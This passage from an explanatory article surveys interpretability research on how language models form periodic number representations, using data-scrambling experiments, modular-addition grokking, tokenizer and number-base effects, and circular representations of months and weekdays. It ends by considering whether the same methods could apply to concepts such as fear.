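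If there is no peak at all, the groups have identical averages, which leaves a linear probe little to work with. (The paper's theorem says that such a probe could do no better than chance, which is slightly too strong. If all even numbers were at 0, and half of the odd ones were at −1 and half at 1, the averages would be equal, but a boundary at 0.5 would sort three quarters of the numbers correctly.)

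Real networks can also have strong peaks even when probes cannot recover the remainders. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text token by token and carries forward a running memory. When Fu and colleagues trained one on the same text as a transformer, it developed a stronger peak at period 10 than the transformer did, but probes for every remainder stayed near chance. Its vectors for numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the probes could not reliably tell one last digit from another. The strengths of its peaks closely resembled those in the plain counts, so the LSTM had probably learned little about each number except how common it is.

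### Scrambling the numbers

For their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Then they trained new ones under conditions that removed some of the information about numbers:

- They replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is in the corpus.
- They replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other texts, in their original order.
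- They left the text unchanged but divided it into segments with at most one, two or eight numbers, and prevented the model from looking beyond the current segment.
- They cut the text into short windows of a fixed length.

The peaks remained after all of these changes, even the random replacement. The probes gave very different results. The table shows Cohen's kappa for the last digit, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An untrained model should score 0 because its vectors are random, so the retained share is each score divided by 85.4.

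| Condition | What the model can still learn from | Kappa | Retained share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Everything | 85.4 | 100 |
| At most eight numbers in view | Text and a few other numbers | 77.2 | 90 |
| At most two numbers in view | Text and one other number | 53.0 | 62 |
| One number in view | Text only | 45.0 | 53 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | Nearby text and numbers | 72.0 | 84 |
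| Windows of 2 tokens | The neighbouring token | 40.6 | 48 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | The order of the numbers | 28.8 | 34 |
| Numbers replaced at random | How common each number is | About 0 | 0 |

The frequency of numbers therefore explains the peaks but not the grouping by last digit, which the model can learn only from numbers in context. Both the surrounding words and the other numbers help, and their contributions probably overlap. The effect of the other numbers is hard to isolate, because a segment with only one number also contains less text, and shorter windows lower the score on their own.

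Surprisingly, nearly half of the grouping remains when the model sees only two tokens at a time. English spelling may be part of the reason, since the letters after a number often depend on its last digit, as in 21st, 22nd and 23rd. Prices, percentages and dates also have their own patterns.

These experiments trace a representation to a general property of the text, whereas influence functions trace a model's behaviour to particular sentences. But the experiments can't separate copying from reconstruction, because swapping the numbers destroys the pattern in "21st" and also turns a true statement such as "12 is an even number" into nonsense. Researchers could separate the two by deleting only the passages that discuss even numbers, last digits or divisibility, and keeping the ordinary uses of numbers.

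The models learned mainly the properties that depend on a number's last digit. With the original text, kappa was 96.1 for telling even numbers from odd and 34.9 for remainders after division by 4, which depend on the last two digits. It was near chance for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9, which depend on all the digits. Larger models trained on more text do better on the same probes.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | mod 3 | mod 7 | mod 9 | mod 10 |
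|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.124 | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

It isn't obvious at a glance from how 438 is written that it is divisible by 3. The large models may have learned these groups from multiplication tables and worked examples, or formed them because they help with arithmetic. The scrambling experiments can't show which explanation is right, because the 300-million-parameter models hardly had these groups to begin with.

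Fu and colleagues also trained two of their models further on sums with six and nine digits. The model first trained on normal text improved much faster than the one first trained on random numbers. This suggests that the grouping is useful, but the model trained on random numbers also lacked everything else that text conveys about numbers, such as which ones are large.

### The same text, different networks

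The choice of network can matter as much as the text. Adding residual connections to the LSTM, which let information bypass a layer, raised its kappa from about chance to 39 for the last digit and 85 for even and odd. The text already contained the necessary evidence, but the original LSTM had failed to learn it.

The optimiser had a smaller effect. The transformer scored 85.4 for the last digit with Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW, a difference about as large as the loss from cutting the text into windows of 64 tokens. Muon was also better for the Gated DeltaNet architecture (77.8 against 69.7) but slightly worse for Mamba-2 (76.7 against 80.1). Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one therefore makes sense only if both use the same architecture and optimiser.

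Older methods that learn word vectors only from which words occur near each other scored 27.1 and 29.3, about a third of the transformer's score.

### Learning from sums alone

Models can also form periodic number representations without any text. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained on 30% of all possible sums. It memorised these quickly but could solve the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the training sums. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

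The trained network places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. For a given frequency k, it scores each possible answer c to the sum a + b by approximately

cos(2πk (a + b − c) / 113),

which is highest when c is correct. A single frequency doesn't distinguish the answers well. In the example, with k = 14, the correct answer 7 gets 1 and the wrong answer 8 still gets 0.71. With k = 52, however, 8 gets −0.97. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies, and only the correct answer does well on all of them. Removing these frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing the other 95% made it slightly better.

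This network rediscovered circular addition, because its training data contained only the answers to sums, with no circles or waves. The periods it uses seem to depend on chance and on the network's design. Its five frequencies correspond to periods between about 2.2 and 8.1, none related to ten. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that transformers of this kind use between three and eight frequencies, that one-layer networks without attention use many more, and that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism.

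For ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around to 0, the evidence first suggested that models get their representation of numbers from human text. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, which had already learned from text, to add two numbers up to 260. It got 99.74% of new sums right by combining slow and fast waves. For 15 + 93, the slow waves give more weight to answers near 108, and the fast ones give more weight to even numbers and numbers that end in 8. When the researchers started the same architecture from random weights and trained it on sums, it developed no such waves and got only 94.44% right, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

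A smaller version, GPT-2 small, reached 53.95% accuracy on addition when trained from random weights. It reached 100% when it was given number vectors from a model trained on text and only had to learn the rest. Zhou and colleagues concluded that learning from text is crucial for this way of adding.

Fu and colleagues found that this depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers. In the experiments with GPT-2, each number and answer was a single token. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits. To add 482,734 and 100,591, a model has to add 734 and 591, output 325, and carry 1 to the next group. Each token of the answer is therefore a sum modulo 1,000. Since 1,000 is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10, reducing a sum modulo 1,000 doesn't change its remainder when divided by any of these numbers, so circles with these periods help the model find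 the answer.

Models trained only on sums of numbers with up to nine digits developed clear peaks and nearly perfect groups for 2, 5 and 10, with either optimiser. Models trained on three-digit numbers whose sum was at most 999 did not. Their probes stayed near chance, and the peaks varied from run to run. One AdamW run learned to add new pairs of numbers, while another never did. In a further test with six-digit sums, a tokenizer with groups of three digits led to the usual peaks and groups, but one that turned most numbers into single tokens did not. (The second tokenizer also has far more tokens to learn, each of which appears less often, so the lack of carrying may not be the only reason.)

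### What depends on base ten

Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in three number systems to test whether the periods come from the human habit of counting in tens.

| Base | Remainders a probe can read |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | None |

The periods in a model's representation of numbers depend on the base the numbers are written in. In base 15, a number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 3 or 5, but not whether it is even. Checking that requires adding up all the digits, as people do in base 10 to check whether a number is divisible by 3. Whether a model groups numbers into even and odd can therefore depend on how people write them, even though evenness seems as natural as any concept in mathematics.

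Fu and colleagues explain the result for base 16 with a theorem about remainders. A sum modulo 10 splits into two independent and easier sums, one modulo 2 and one modulo 5, and a sum modulo 15 splits into sums modulo 3 and modulo 5. A sum modulo 16 can't be split this way because 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2. This may explain why the groups are less useful to the model in base 16, but it doesn't rule them out. In base 16, the last digit still shows whether a number is even, and a model could have used that.

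People's choice of base and engineers' choice of tokenizer determined which remainders were useful. Given these, the need to carry was enough to produce the groups without human examples. Circles may depend even less on convention, since they also appear in addition modulo 113, where digits play no role. This fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis well, because the models form similar representations for the same kind of sum and different ones when the base or the tokenizer changes.

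The results show that ordinary language models could learn the same representation from human text or from long sums, and their training text contains both. The scrambling experiments show that a model with 300 million parameters can learn it from human text, but they don't show how much long sums contribute in a much larger model.

### Months and weekdays

Language models also arrange the months in a circle, and in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace this to simple word statistics. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. In symbols,

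log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] ≈ K(tᵢ − tⱼ),

where P(i, j) is the probability that months i and j occur close together, P(i) and P(j) are their individual probabilities, and tᵢ and tⱼ are their places in the year. For word vectors that learn only from such statistics, the researchers prove that this relationship produces a circle. For years of history, which don't repeat, it produces an open curve.

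They then deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, so lists such as "January, February, March" no longer had any influence. (They left out May, which is also a common verb.) The vectors still formed a circle with the months in the right order. The information about their order comes from seasonal words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". A small set of very seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

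Deleting the direct evidence for the order of the months doesn't remove that order from the vectors, because the time of year affects so much of the vocabulary. The order is therefore a reconstructed concept in this experiment, though part of what the vectors recover is the cycle of the seasons, which exists without people, while the division into twelve months is a convention. The proof covers only simple word vectors, but the shapes it predicts also match those in large language models.

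A model can represent the months as a circle without using the circle to calculate. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the circle.

When the researchers copied the relevant activity from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Copying activity from 6 + 8 into a question about months made it answer February. The waves the model uses for the sum have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 12. So human base ten shapes how the model reasons about a cycle of twelve months, even though it also has a circular representation of the months available.

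*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that the model behaves as if the circle of weekdays had only seven separate states. If the circle represented time continuously, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might stand for Monday night. But mentioning a time of day moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the representation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

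### From numbers to fear

Numbers are unusually easy to study because everyone agrees on facts such as the remainder when 437 is divided by 10, so the labels for a probe are never in doubt. Emotions such as fear have no agreed labels of this kind. If a model arranges emotions smoothly, researchers also need to run the test that weekdays failed and check whether points between two emotions represent anything in the model, since they may not.

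Swapping words between texts would also remove much less of the evidence for fear than swapping number tokens would for numbers, because nearly everything a model learns about the token 437 comes from the places where that token appears. If researchers exchanged "afraid" with other emotion words throughout a corpus, the vector for "afraid" would lose its meaning, but characters in stories would still run and hide. The model could still form the concept but lack the right word for it. A probe on that vector would miss this, so researchers would have to test the model's activity while it processes descriptions of frightening situations.

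The example of the months suggests that even deleting the emotion words might change little, because fear, like the time of year, affects which other words people use. Karkada and colleagues suggest that models may also arrange colour, temperature and age through such statistics. All of these vary along a scale or around a circle, and emotions do too, to some extent, since they range from unpleasant to pleasant. It is less clear whether the same explanation works for a concept such as fairness, which has no obvious counterpart to the time of year.

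The second route is even harder to apply to fear. Grouping numbers by their remainders helps a model add with carrying, and researchers can change which remainders help by changing the base. To study fear this way, they would need to design a world in which danger matters to the learner, and their design choices could easily build the concept in, as with fairness.
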